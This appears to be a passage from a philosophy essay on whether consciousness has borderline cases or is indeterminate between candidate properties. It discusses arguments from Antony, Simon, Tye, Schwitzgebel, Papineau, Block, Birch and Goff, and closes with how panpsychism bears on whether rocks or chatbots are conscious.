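Antony tests premise 4 on two features, duration and intensity. Neither is suitable, because a brief, weak experience is still an experience. As Chin notes, this doesn't prove that no suitable feature exists, so the argument is a challenge to find one. Antony extends his conclusion from states to creatures, since a creature is conscious if and only if it can have conscious states.

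Antony also has a shorter argument. Nobody who understands the word "child" can regard a seventy-year-old as a borderline child, but we can seriously consider drawing the boundary of consciousness between humans and all other animals, somewhere near fish, or nowhere at all. He concludes that people who call fish borderline conscious are relying on a materialist theory rather than on the concept of consciousness. Chin replies that Antony never explains why the borderline cases of every vague concept must fall within a narrow region. We may leave the region open for consciousness simply because we expect to learn more from science about where it lies.

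Premise 3 is also open to question. Chin points out that dualists and idealists talk about brains too. A dualist can accept that experiences accompany certain brain states, and an idealist can accept that brain states exist while believing that they are ultimately mental. So we can arrange cases by their neural features without assuming materialism. But this answers only part of Antony's worry. Given a row of increasingly complex brains, a dualist can still believe that experience begins at one exact point in it. The row gives us borderline cases of consciousness only if we also assume that consciousness is indeterminate in the intermediate brains.

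Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but objects to premise 1. Taken literally, Antony's requirement is too easy to meet, because conscious and nonconscious things all share the feature of existing. If Antony means that variation in a single feature must explain why each case is clear or borderline, the requirement may be too strict. Simon cites Berit Brogaard's argument that even "bald" would fail it.

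Schwitzgebel grants premise 1 for the sake of argument. If fully understanding a vague concept requires a good grasp of its borderline cases, then either consciousness is not vague or we do not fully understand the concept. He chooses the second option and compares our position with that of people in the year 1500. They knew gold and living things by example, and they might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold while life was all or nothing. The truth is closer to the reverse, but they still succeeded in referring to gold and living things. We may likewise be referring successfully to consciousness even if we are wrong about whether it has a sharp boundary.

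Antony agrees that biologists replaced a sharp concept of life with a vague one, and that scientists might one day do the same for consciousness. But he thinks they are not yet justified in doing so. He argues that until materialists can explain consciousness as well as biologists explain life, our sharp concept gives us reason to believe that their theories are either false or not about consciousness. Chin objects that, by this standard, the first biologists who rejected the vital force should have distrusted their own theories until those theories had succeeded.

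Chin also argues that because people commonly judge octopuses and fish to be borderline conscious, a theory of concepts that makes those judgements unintelligible is probably wrong. This reply is weaker, because Chin uses "borderline" for any case in which we can give no definite verdict, and acknowledges that most of us still believe there must be a fact about whether octopuses are conscious. Our hesitation may only be uncertainty, which Antony can accept.

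### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon thinks Antony's argument depends too heavily on a guess about how the mind stores concepts. He bases his own argument on how we recognise borderline cases. Suppose Al is five feet ten inches tall, in a room of European men of ordinary height. Anyone who fully understands "tall" can see from this description why Al is a borderline case. Simon calls such a description a positive characterisation. "Borderline tall" is not one, because it doesn't show what makes Al borderline.

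Simon believes that every borderline case of every word has a positive characterisation, even if nobody has yet given it. He thinks competent speakers can in principle detect vagueness, because part of what makes a case borderline is that certain attitudes, such as caution in drawing inferences, are appropriate towards anything that fits its description.

He then brings in zombies, the imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. Philosophers usually argue from the claim that zombies are conceivable to the claim that they are possible, and then to the conclusion that physicalism is false. Simon needs only the first claim. Simplified, his argument runs:

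1. Every borderline case has a positive characterisation, from which a fully competent speaker could work out that it is borderline.
2. However complete a physical description is, a fully competent speaker cannot rule out that it describes a creature that determinately lacks experience.
3. A borderline conscious creature does not determinately lack experience.
4. Therefore, no physical description is a positive characterisation of a borderline conscious creature.
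5. No description in terms of experience is one either.
6. Therefore, no creature is borderline conscious.

In the earlier case of a creature with a workspace of intermediate size, we could know everything about how its parts share information and still coherently suppose that it feels nothing. The description therefore cannot show us that the creature is a borderline case, in the way that Al's height shows us that he is one. Simon says the same of physical or functional descriptions of fish, slugs and people in minimally conscious states.

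Simon defends premise 5 by considering possible descriptions of borderline consciousness. Descriptions of falling asleep or of barely audible sounds suggest vagueness, but they fit equally well with a sharp line that we cannot find. We might instead describe a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing at all, where it is vague which. But then we need a positive characterisation of borderline pain, which is just as hard to find. Simon accepts that we might one day develop better concepts, perhaps by learning about the inner nature of matter, and that consciousness could then have borderline cases.

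Type-A physicalists can reject premise 2, because they deny that zombies are conceivable on reflection. Type-B physicalists cannot reject it, because they accept that zombies are conceivable. Their usual reply is that zombies are nevertheless impossible, but this doesn't help them, since Simon never says that zombies are possible. His argument therefore threatens borderline consciousness on type-B physicalism, the most popular version of physicalism.

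Type-B physicalists can reject premise 1 instead. They believe that "consciousness" refers to some physical property that we cannot identify just by understanding the word. If that property has borderline cases, then so does consciousness, whether or not competent speakers can recognise them. For example, if consciousness were neural activity at roughly 40 cycles per second, a brain whose activity was a borderline case of "roughly 40" would be borderline conscious. Simon replies that this description implies that the case is borderline but does not show what makes it so. But a physicalist who thinks the indeterminacy lies in the brain has no obvious reason to expect the meaning of a word to reveal it.

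Type-B physicalists already accept something similar about clear cases. They admit that nobody can work out from a physical description alone that a wide-awake adult is conscious, but they don't conclude that the adult is unconscious. Simon therefore needs a reason to demand more from descriptions of borderline cases, and he argues that vagueness, unlike consciousness, depends on how we ought to use words.

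This reason also limits what Simon can conclude. He distinguishes being borderline, in his technical sense, from being indeterminate. He mentions Saul Kripke's suggestion that nothing settles exactly what we mean by "plus". If Kripke is right, "plus" is indeterminate but not vague, because ordinary speakers could never be expected to notice the indeterminacy. By this standard, there might be no fact about whether a snail is conscious even if the word "conscious" has no borderline cases. Simon acknowledges that his argument leaves some other forms of indeterminacy open. Schwitzgebel needs only the claim that experience is sometimes neither determinately present nor determinately absent, so he could accept much of what Simon says about vagueness and keep his own conclusion.

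### Tye's sharp ingredient

Tye used to believe that consciousness is vague. In a 2021 book, he presents a paradox. If consciousness is a physical state, it must have borderline cases, because every physical state that could plausibly be consciousness has them. But we cannot conceive of a borderline case of consciousness, and Tye thinks the best explanation is that consciousness is sharp.

To resolve the paradox, Tye introduces consciousness*, which he distinguishes from the consciousness of people and animals. The review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes consciousness* as a basic "what-it's-likeness" without any content. All the smallest particles have it, so it never first appears at some point in nature. In some complex systems, the particles make up states that represent the world and are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. Consciousness* is then transferred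 from the particles to those states. What each state represents gives the experience its particular character, so seeing red feels different from seeing green. Rocks and trees have no poised states, so nothing is transferred to them. Tye compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant but which may or may not be elegant as a whole.

However, states can be more or less poised, and Tye admits that it can be vague whether a system has the right arrangement. According to the review, he holds that the transfer is always sharp: it either happens or does not. Two animals might then have almost identical borderline arrangements, yet one would have experiences and the other none. Tye rejects ordinary physicalism partly because it would have to draw such an arbitrary line. Schwitzgebel instead reads Tye as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right arrangement, and therefore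 whether it is conscious. This avoids the arbitrary line but brings back the borderline conscious animals that Tye says we cannot conceive. On either reading, adding a sharp ingredient to every particle does not explain how the consciousness of whole animals could be sharp.

The reviewer thinks that Tye gives up too quickly on the simplest solution, accepting that consciousness is vague. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force that a thing either had or lacked. We have since dropped the vital force, and we now call viruses borderline. Tye rejects the comparison because, he argues, we can deny that there was ever a vital force, but it would be absurd to deny that there was ever any feeling. The reviewer replies that nobody has to deny this. We may be wrong to think of feeling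 as something extra and non-physical, and this mistake may be why it seems to have no borderline cases.

### Could we imagine borderline consciousness if it existed?

All three arguments depend partly on our inability to produce a convincing borderline case. This inability would be good evidence against borderline cases only if we could expect to produce a convincing one in a world where they existed.

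Thomas Nagel distinguished two ways of imagining a conscious state. We can imagine it from the inside, by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it, or from the outside, by picturing or describing the creature that has it. The reviewer of Tye's book observes that imagining a borderline state from the inside would require a state that resembles it, which would itself be at best borderline conscious. So even if borderline states were common, we could never clearly succeed in imagining one this way.

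Schwitzgebel thinks it is contradictory to demand to know what a borderline conscious state is like before believing that such states exist, because by definition a borderline state is not determinately like anything. The demand resembles refusing to believe in borderline green shades until one matches a sample of definite green. No borderline shade could match the sample, so the lack of a match is not evidence that such shades don't exist.

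Geoffrey Hall's reply in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022) draws on the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. According to the Notre Dame review, he argues that vagueness in consciousness might extend to our knowledge of it and prevent us from definitely knowing of any borderline cases. Suppose a woman could recognise her own borderline states only by being aware of them. If it is vague whether she is having an experience, it may also be vague whether she is aware of one, and therefore whether she knows anything about it. Borderline consciousness would then explain why she fails to find a clear example. If Hall is right, Antony and Simon cannot assume that competent people would recognise a borderline case if there were one.

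Imagining a borderline case from the outside is easier. We can describe a medium-sized workspace in as much detail as we like. The description won't strike us as one of borderline consciousness, but a description of a fully awake brain doesn't strike us as one of consciousness either, so the problem isn't specific to borderline cases.

Antony considers a version of this reply and answers that the limits of introspection do not show that the boundary of consciousness is blurred. Schwitzgebel agrees, because he argues for borderline consciousness from the graded physical basis of consciousness. But if we would fail to imagine borderline cases whether or not they exist, our failure is very weak evidence either way.

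Our inability to imagine borderline consciousness would be stronger evidence against it if we had independent reason to think that we could imagine everything about consciousness. Schwitzgebel compares the objector to a schoolchild who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep. The child's complaint would be fair if every number had to be a possible count of sheep. Philip Goff, whom the same intuition leads to panpsychism, offers such a reason. He believes that attending to an experience in the right way reveals its whole essence. Schwitzgebel replies that most naturalists would reject this, since introspection is fallible and reveals nothing of the underlying brain processes. Even a complete grasp of an essence might leave borderline cases unresolved. For example, we may know that gold is the element with 79 protons and still not know whether an atom partway through splitting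 counts as gold.

Schwitzgebel credits Ryan McElhaney with an objection that does not depend on imagining anything from the inside. Of two men who are definitely not bald, one can be closer to baldness than the other, but a faint itch and a severe headache both seem to be simply conscious, with neither closer to the border. Schwitzgebel answers that some vague words work in the same way. Cars, bicycles and buses are all equally vehicles, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle. He also suggests that less vivid or less widely available experiences might be closer to the border, though he prefers not to rely on this. The vehicle example is enough to answer the objection, because it shows that a word can be vague even if its familiar instances are all equally clear.

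### What each side has to give up

Anyone who treats the intuition as a discovery about consciousness has to reject several common theories of it. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of the identity theory (on which experiences are brain states), functionalism and even dualism are false, because they all link consciousness to complex physical or functional properties, which have borderline cases. For example, a dualist who says that nonphysical experiences occur whenever a brain is complex enough still has to explain what happens when it is vague whether a brain is complex enough. Simon adds that if "conscious" refers to exactly one of many almost identical physical properties, materialists must explain why it refers to that one and not to its neighbours.

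The objection holds only if our concept of consciousness is correct. That concept might be sharp even though consciousness itself is not, just as people once had a sharp concept of life. Antony would then be right about our concept, but Schwitzgebel would still be right that consciousness can be borderline.

Those who accept borderline consciousness give up less, but they can no longer treat imagining a state from the inside as a test of whether it is possible. They must also admit that we understand consciousness less well than we seem to when we introspect. And they have to believe, based on a general argument about brains, in states that nobody can remember or describe from the inside. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this is unsatisfying, but he thinks we might have grown used to such states if they mattered enough in daily life for us to have a word for them.

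The evidence favours treating the intuition as a fact about our concept of consciousness. Schwitzgebel, Hall and the reviewer of Tye's book explain it in ways compatible with borderline consciousness, while those who trust the intuition have to abandon most existing theories or accept a sharp line that they cannot explain. But this conclusion depends on naturalism, because someone who already believes that consciousness is fundamental doesn't need to explain the intuition away.

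Whether consciousness can have borderline cases also affects Chalmers's fading qualia argument. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same work, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If the final system had no experience, experience either vanished with a single replacement or faded gradually while the person kept reporting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon system would be conscious. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, avoids this conclusion by assuming that consciousness is vague at its boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure. Anyone convinced by Antony, Simon or Tye that consciousness has no vague boundary would have to find another answer to Chalmers.

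## Whether the word "consciousness" picks out a single property

Schwitzgebel asks how much of some property, such as information sharing, a system needs in order to be conscious. This assumes that "conscious" refers to one property with a blurred edge. The materialist David Papineau doubts this. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he argues that several properties have an equal claim to the word, so there is no fact about whether a creature with only some of them is conscious. On this view, the word has kind indeterminacy, like "liberal" in Schwitzgebel's conversation with his niece.

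### Properties that always occur together

Papineau starts with how scientists study an experience such as pain. They look for a physical property that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. This test rules out many candidates. Brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains cannot be pain itself, because people report other pains without it. Activity common to pain and sensations of heat cannot be pain either, because it also occurs when people say they are not in pain.

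Papineau points out that even if one type of neural activity matched people's reports perfectly, other properties would have to match them equally well. The activity has a causal organisation, which we could describe without mentioning neurons, and in humans this organisation is present exactly when the activity is. We can describe it at several levels, from physiology to computation, and each level gives another candidate for what "consciousness" picks out. Theories that identify experiences with representations of the world add more candidates. On most accounts, for example, a person can represent water only if she has the right causal or historical connection to it. An experience might then be the whole representation, including this connection, or only the part inside her head.

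To choose between the candidates, we would need a being that has one without the other. Papineau imagines a silicon duplicate of a person, with the same detailed organisation but a different chemistry. When pricked with a pin, the duplicate feels pain if pain is the organisation, but not if pain is the neural activity. Asking it won't help, because its organisation guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" in either case.

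Although this might seem to cast doubt on other people's reports too, Papineau replies that materialism gives us independent reason to trust them. It implies that beings who are alike in the relevant physical respects have the same experiences, and human brains are alike in those respects. He accepts that if a surgeon replaced someone's pain mechanisms with silicon parts organised in the same way, we could not use that person's reports to find out which property pain is. He also accepts that if men and women turned out to have different neural mechanisms for pain, women could take other women's reports at face value but not men's.

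### Block's harder problem

Ned Block had described a similar impasse in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*. The "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why a brain state gives rise to a particular experience, or to any experience at all. Block adds the problem of how we could know whether a creature physically unlike us is conscious. This second problem arises for anyone who thinks that consciousness is real, that we cannot define it by its functions, and that it probably has a scientific nature.

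Block's example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense associates with ours, but they depend on fundamentally different physical mechanisms. Data is less like us than Papineau's duplicate, which also copies our organisation in detail.

Block argues that even if consciousness helps cause our behaviour, we cannot infer that it also helps cause Data's. He compares two computers that perform the same calculations, one using electricity and the other using fluid. The fluid helps cause the behaviour of the computer that uses it, but we cannot infer from this that the electrical one contains fluid too.

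Even a complete theory of human consciousness might not tell us which other creatures are conscious. If scientists found that our consciousness depends on a certain kind of oscillation, they could extend the theory to silicon creatures with the same oscillation. They still wouldn't know whether creatures that perform the same functions without it are conscious. We could propose that consciousness is either our mechanism or theirs, but Block sees no way to justify this. We believe that water is H2O because the identity explains things, such as why ice floats, and an either-or identity would explain nothing comparable. Similarly, molten glass hardens without forming a crystal lattice, and we treat this as a different process from freezing instead of widening the definition of freezing to cover both.

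Block concludes that we have no good grounds for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and that we have no idea what such grounds would be. He allows that future concepts might change this.

### Whale oil

Block thinks that Data may be conscious, not conscious or a borderline case, and that our not knowing which is no reason to deny that there is a fact of the matter. Papineau thinks there is no such fact for a creature like the silicon duplicate. Balog's *Hard, Harder, Hardest* (2020) accordingly separates Block's harder problem, about what we can know, from a "hardest problem" about what our concepts of experience refer to.

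Papineau illustrates his view with an example from Block. The Inuit had a traditional word for whale oil, and then a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked just like it. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with the right appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry or biological origin. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, because both had always applied to the same things, so past usage did not settle the question. Papineau believes that the same is true of "pain" and "conscious". In his view, not even God could know whether the duplicate is conscious, because there is no fact of the matter.

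Papineau recognises that our inability to find an answer does not by itself show that there is none. He argues from a theory of reference on which our basic concepts of experience refer to whatever they track, and they track human experience. Since the neural activity and its organisation occur in exactly the same human cases, our concepts track both, and nothing makes them refer to one rather than the other.

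Block had already replied to this view, which Papineau and the philosopher Hartry Field put to him in comments on a draft. The Inuit could have settled their question by coining a term, "oily stuff", for anything that looks like oil and is used like oil. Block thinks no such decision would settle the question about Data. Even if we reserved "conscious" for creatures with our biology, we could still ask whether Data's states feel the same as ours.

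Papineau agrees that a question seems to remain, but he blames this on a tendency to think like dualists. We think about pain by having or imagining a pain, so a description of neurons or their organisation seems to leave out the pain itself. We then assume that pain is a further property, which the duplicate must either have or lack. If materialism is true, there is no such further property. Someone who keeps asking about it is like a person who knows the new oil's chemistry, origin, appearance and use but still asks whether it is really whale oil.

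Block's reply does not refute Papineau, because "feels the same as ours" may be indeterminate in the same way as "conscious". It also leaves materialists without an account of what makes "conscious" refer to one candidate and not another. They could insist that something does, even if we can never discover what, but this would be much like the epistemicist claim that "bald" has a hidden threshold. However, Papineau's argument depends on his theory of reference, so materialists who reject that theory can resist his conclusion.

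### Birds, fish and robots

The argument also applies to real animals. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, uses F for the functional property that goes with human consciousness, such as information entering a global workspace, and N for the neural mechanism that produces F in humans. The evidence links human consciousness to the neocortex, which evolved after the ancestors of mammals split from other lineages, so N is probably limited to mammals. Birds, reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects may have evolved F with different mechanisms, and robots might one day have it too. If nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to F or N, it is indeterminate whether any of these animals or robots is conscious.

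Birch calls boundary indeterminacy "mild" because he expects few living species to fall near the boundary, and he calls kind indeterminacy "radical" because it could affect most animals. Kind indeterminacy affects only animals that have one of the properties F and N without the other, since an animal with both is conscious whichever property the word refers to, and an animal with neither is not conscious. The number of animals in doubt depends on how precisely we describe the candidate properties. For example, a bird might have a global workspace of some kind, but not one with the specific architecture of ours.

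Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion using an analogy. He imagines someone who often remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood". The places she describes this way are prosperous and have low gun ownership. To find out which feature she means, we could take her to a country where the two do not go together and see which places she describes that way. Carruthers thinks we form the concept of consciousness similarly, by noticing our own experiences and thinking "that sort of thing". To test whether the concept applies to a bird's mental state, a person would have to be in that state and judge it from the inside, and Carruthers denies that there is any fact about what that person would judge.

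Nicholas Shea suggests another way to determine what a concept refers to, which is to find the property that explains why predictions made with it succeed. If a speaker correctly predicts that litter will soon disappear from "that sort of neighbourhood", and prosperity explains why she is right, then she is referring to prosperity. We also make successful predictions about consciousness, such as that people are more likely to remember what they consciously perceive. Birch replies that F and N explain this success equally well, one in terms of cognition and the other in terms of neurons. Predictions about animals with F but not N might help us choose between them, but to know whether those predictions had succeeded, we would already have to know whether the animals were conscious. He thinks Shea's proposal is more useful for choosing between broader and narrower functional properties, since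 one of them may include exactly the detail that the explanation needs. The proposal could therefore shorten the list of candidates without reducing it to one.

### Does the argument need materialism?

The argument requires type-B materialism. Dualists and type-B materialists both reject functional definitions of consciousness, but dualists can say that "conscious" refers to the property that fits our intuitive descriptions, such as being private and irreducible to anything physical. Type-B materialists think many of these descriptions are false, so they cannot use them to choose between F and N. For a dualist, the laws that connect physical states with experiences determine whether the duplicate is conscious, even if we never discover them.

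Dualism has its own difficulty with vagueness. In *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, Goff (2014) argues that dualists who treat vagueness as a feature of language must say it is never vague whether something is conscious. These dualists would avoid kind indeterminacy, but they would have to accept that, if some large objects are conscious and others are not, a slight change to a single particle could make the difference. Goff finds this deeply implausible.

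Functionalists who define consciousness by its role can also avoid Papineau's conclusion. They may have to say whether "conscious" refers to the role or to the state that fills it in humans, but they can treat this as a simple ambiguity. Birch adds that panpsychists mostly avoid it, since they too posit a special property that fits our intuitive descriptions. The problem could still arise for those who identify the consciousness of whole animals with whatever property our judgements about ourselves track.

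### The duplicate's own point of view

One objection is that the duplicate either feels something or doesn't, whatever our words mean. About pain, Papineau replies that the duplicate definitely feels however it feels, but that it is indeterminate whether this is similar enough to human pain for our word "pain" to apply.

That reply cannot work for consciousness in general, because anything that definitely feels some way is conscious. Papineau instead says that the duplicate has its own "mode of being", as do cats, slugs, plants and stones. He doubts that the phrase "like something to be" draws a sharp line among these modes of being. The duplicate's physical states are definite, and it is indeterminate only whether they resemble ours enough to count as conscious.

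The second reply is consistent with the first but much harder to accept. When the question was whether the duplicate is in pain, we could picture it as having an inner life that our vocabulary fails to classify, but now it is indeterminate whether the duplicate has an inner life at all. Anyone who cannot conceive of borderline consciousness will have the same difficulty here, and Papineau can only answer that the difficulty comes from thinking like a dualist.

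The duplicate's own statements do not settle whether it is conscious in our sense either. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves our capacity for introspection and forms a concept of consciousness that is indeterminate between F and the mechanism that produces F in birds. By the same reasoning, the silicon duplicate's word "conscious" would be indeterminate between its organisation and its silicon mechanism. It has both, so it would be right to call itself conscious in its own sense. But it would be indeterminate whether we were conscious in that sense, just as it is indeterminate whether the duplicate is conscious in ours.

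### Do examples pick out one obvious property?

Schwitzgebel thinks his examples of conscious states share one obvious property, and that "conscious" refers to it. We may not know which physical or functional property it is, if it is either, but he thinks there is little indeterminacy about which property we mean.

However, pointing to examples often fails to identify a single property. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, imagine someone who points at a shoe and says "that". The speaker could mean this particular shoe, shoes in general or a kind of leather. Schwitzgebel does better because he also gives negative examples, such as the growth of fingernails, which rule out properties like "happening in a living person". But these examples do not separate F from N, since both are present when we feel fear after a near-accident and absent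 when our fingernails grow. Obviousness doesn't separate them either, because in humans we never notice one without the other.

Schwitzgebel might say that "conscious" refers to whichever candidate marks a real division in nature. According to *Ethics without sentience*, a summary of François Kammerer's work, Kammerer objects that there are at least two such candidates, one neural and one functional. Choosing the one most useful to science, as Schwitzgebel does for quasi-consciousness, may not help, because different properties may be useful to different sciences. Chin compares consciousness to species, which biologists define in different ways for different purposes. He proposes that each group of scientists may stipulate which property it means by "conscious", within limits set by the evidence. Each group could then say whether the duplicate is conscious, but two groups could give opposite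 answers without disagreeing about any fact.

Brown and Papineau believe it is also indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to anything. Illusionists and type-B materialists agree that everything is physical, and disagree only about whether a physical state could count as conscious. Brown and Papineau note that scientists gave up "caloric" when they learned that heat is not a fluid, but astronomers kept "star" after learning that stars are not attached to celestial spheres. They think past usage required neither choice, and that it does not settle whether to keep "conscious". Schwitzgebel's neutral definition avoids this indeterminacy, but leaves open which physical or functional property his examples share.

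Schwitzgebel's reply therefore does not show that "conscious" refers to a single property, and he says only that he hopes the word does. But his argument for borderline cases does not depend on there being a single property. If the word has several candidate referents and each has a graded basis, each will have borderline cases.

### How the two kinds of indeterminacy differ

| | Boundary indeterminacy | Kind indeterminacy |
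|---|---|---|
| Source | A property comes in degrees, and nothing fixes how much is enough | Several properties occur together in humans, and nothing fixes which one "conscious" refers to |
| Example | An animal with a workspace of intermediate size | A silicon duplicate with our organisation but not our biology |
| What would remove it | A decision about how much is enough | A decision about which property we mean |
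| Systems affected | Those with an intermediate amount of the property, even if they share our biology | Those with some of the properties but not others, however sophisticated they are |

Both kinds of indeterminacy can apply to a single animal. Suppose a snail has a very small workspace and no neocortex. If "conscious" refers to our neural mechanism, the snail is not conscious. If it refers to having a workspace, the snail may be a borderline case, and we would still have to decide how large a workspace must be to count. That decision would not affect the silicon duplicate, whose workspace is as large as ours.

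## Panpsychism and which systems it counts as conscious

Boundary and kind indeterminacy both arise for people who explain consciousness in terms of nonconscious things. They have to say which physical or functional property consciousness is, and how much of that property is enough. Panpsychists deny that consciousness comes from anything nonconscious, because they think the most basic physical things already have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* entry, this does not imply that electrons have hopes or that rocks have minds, though critics often think it does. Most panpsychists today believe that electrons have only extremely simple experiences and no thoughts, and a rock need not be conscious just because its particles are.

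### What matter does and what it is

The most popular version is Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell, who set out the underlying idea about physics in 1927. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Physicists describe only what matter does.
2. Matter must also have an intrinsic nature, meaning what it is apart from what it does.
3. The only intrinsic nature we know is that of our own experiences, which (unless dualism is true) belong to the matter of our brains.
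4. The simplest hypothesis is that other matter has the same kind of nature.
5. Therefore, basic matter is probably conscious.

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff illustrates premise 1 with the electron. To know an electron's mass is to know how it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass. To know its negative charge is to know that it repels other negative charges and attracts positive ones. Neither fact describes what it is that resists, attracts and repels.

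Dispositional essentialists reject premise 2. They think that once we have described everything an electron is disposed to do, there is nothing more to know about it. Their opponents reply that this leads to a regress. We understand flammability only if we know what burning is. If burning is itself just a disposition to cause something else, we need to know what that is, and so on. Dispositional essentialists could answer that each disposition gets its identity from its place in the whole network, much as a chess bishop is defined entirely by the moves it can make. Philosophers still dispute whether a whole world could consist of such a network.

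Premise 3 depends on introspection showing us what our brain states are in themselves. Most naturalists doubt this, as Schwitzgebel pointed out in his reply to Goff about imagining borderline cases. Premise 4 generalises from brains, which are a tiny and unusual sample of matter. Panpsychists answer that it is the only sample we have, and that anyone who posits a second kind of intrinsic nature needs a reason. Panprotopsychists instead think that basic matter has properties which are not conscious but which would, in the right combinations, fully explain consciousness. Nobody can yet describe these properties in any detail, so panpsychism is the more definite proposal, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

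Russellian panpsychism also attracts philosophers because it promises to avoid the main difficulties of both dualism and physicalism. Dualists hold that pain is nonphysical, but if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a nonphysical pain seems to make no difference to what the body does. Physicalists avoid this problem but have to explain why brain processes feel like anything, given that zombies seem conceivable. According to *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024), Chalmers presents panpsychism as the synthesis of the best arguments on each side. If pain is the intrinsic nature of a certain brain process, then pain makes you pull your hand from a flame when that process does.

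### Could consciousness come from nothing?

Thomas Nagel gave a different argument in 1979. He assumed that living things consist of ordinary matter, that they really have mental states, and that we cannot deduce those states from physical properties. He also assumed that every property of a complex thing follows intelligibly from the properties of its parts. He concluded that basic matter must have nonphysical properties that imply mental states when combined in the right way.

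Galen Strawson defends the last assumption by comparing consciousness to liquidity. No single water molecule is liquid, but once we know that the molecules slide past one another, we understand why water flows. Strawson thinks that no description of nonconscious particles could explain experience in the same way, and that it would be a miracle if experience appeared without any such explanation. Type-A physicalists reply that there is nothing further to explain. Type-B physicalists accept that we cannot deduce experience from physical facts, but they attribute this to our concepts rather than to the brain. Even if both are wrong, Nagel's argument is compatible with panprotopsychism, since the hidden properties might not themselves be conscious.

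The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes a similar argument in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Universal?*, where he compares consciousness to electric charge. Uncharged particles never add up to a charged object, so charge must be there from the start. But Koch also notes that a photon has no charge, so a property can be fundamental without being everywhere. Some basic particles might therefore be conscious and others not. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018) point out in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being* that ordinary people might then be conscious while exact copies of them in antimatter were not.

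The mathematician William Clifford made a related argument from evolution in 1874. He argued that nobody can point to the place in our line of descent where something as novel as consciousness entered, and concluded that even an amoeba must have something of the same nature as our consciousness, though inconceivably simple. The development of a fetus is just as gradual, and suggests no moment when consciousness begins.

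Schwitzgebel agrees that there is no such moment, but concludes that there were borderline cases. Panpsychists who rely on continuity therefore also need an argument against borderline consciousness.

### Goff's pillar of salt

Goff provides one, aimed at dualists who accept the usual arguments against physicalism but think that consciousness is a property of physical objects such as brains, not of souls. In outline:

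1. These dualists infer what consciousness is from what they can conceive, which works only if our concept of consciousness reveals its nature.
2. A word is vague when speakers have not decided between several precise meanings. "Tall", for example, could mean "at least six feet" or "at least six feet one inch".
3. If our concept of consciousness reveals its nature, and "conscious" is vague, then we should be able to find the precise meanings by reflection.
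4. We find none, except functional definitions, which these dualists reject.
5. Therefore, it is never vague whether something is conscious.
6. It is not a law of nature that a slight change to one particle can make a large conscious object nonconscious.
7. Therefore, if a person is conscious, so is any large object that we could make from her by a series of such changes.

Goff supports premise 1 with an example in which David's favourite property is being a sphere, but his friend knows it only as "David's favourite property". The friend doesn't know what the property is, so he can't learn anything about spheres from what he can imagine about it. Dualists who use the zombie argument must believe that they understand consciousness better than the friend understands this property.

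Goff imagines God turning the biblical Lot's wife into a pillar of salt by adjusting one particle at a time. If she is conscious at the start, the pillar is not, and there are no borderline cases, then a single adjustment must have ended her consciousness. Goff compares a law with this consequence to the discovery that blue balloons turn pink when they contain exactly 42 per cent of one kind of elastic, 38 per cent of another and 20 per cent of a third, and reach a diameter specified to a billionth of a millimetre. We would look for a deeper explanation of this rather than accept it as a basic law. A law of consciousness that was exact to the particle would be far more arbitrary. Goff concludes that these dualists should accept that the pillar of salt is conscious and, by similar steps, that tables are too.

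Someone might object that the particles stop forming a single object at some moment as the woman turns into salt, leaving nothing to be conscious. Goff replies that any such moment would also be arbitrary. If the particles make up a conscious object at one moment, then by premise 6 they still do at the next, and an object must exist to be conscious.

Goff admits that his argument has little force for very small objects, because a law that required at least four particles for consciousness would not be especially arbitrary. The argument therefore supports consciousness in tables but not in electrons, which is the reverse of what most panpsychists believe.

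Goff and Schwitzgebel both reject an arbitrary sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. Schwitzgebel avoids one by accepting borderline cases, while Goff's dualist avoids one by giving up the belief that tables are not conscious. According to Goff, only dualists face this choice. Physicalists can deny, as Papineau does, that our concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is. They then have no reason to expect to find the alternative meanings of "conscious" by reflection. Dualists can also avoid panpsychism by locating vagueness in the world rather than in words, or by accepting the arbitrary law. In *A Wake Up Call*, the philosopher William Robinson denies that dualists need to become panpsychists but agrees that Goff has raised a challenge they must meet.

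### From electrons to rocks and chatbots

Goff's argument bears on one of the main disagreements among panpsychists, which is whether objects made of conscious parts are themselves conscious. Even if electrons are conscious, things made of electrons may not be, just as a football team has no heart of its own although its players have hearts. In a popular book, Goff wrote that most panpsychists will deny that your socks are conscious, although they think the socks consist of conscious things.

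The same applies to a chatbot, which is a program running on computer chips. Panpsychism by itself implies that the electrons in the chips are conscious, like the electrons in a brick, but not that the chips as a whole have any experience. To find out whether they do, we need a further principle about which collections of conscious things are themselves conscious.

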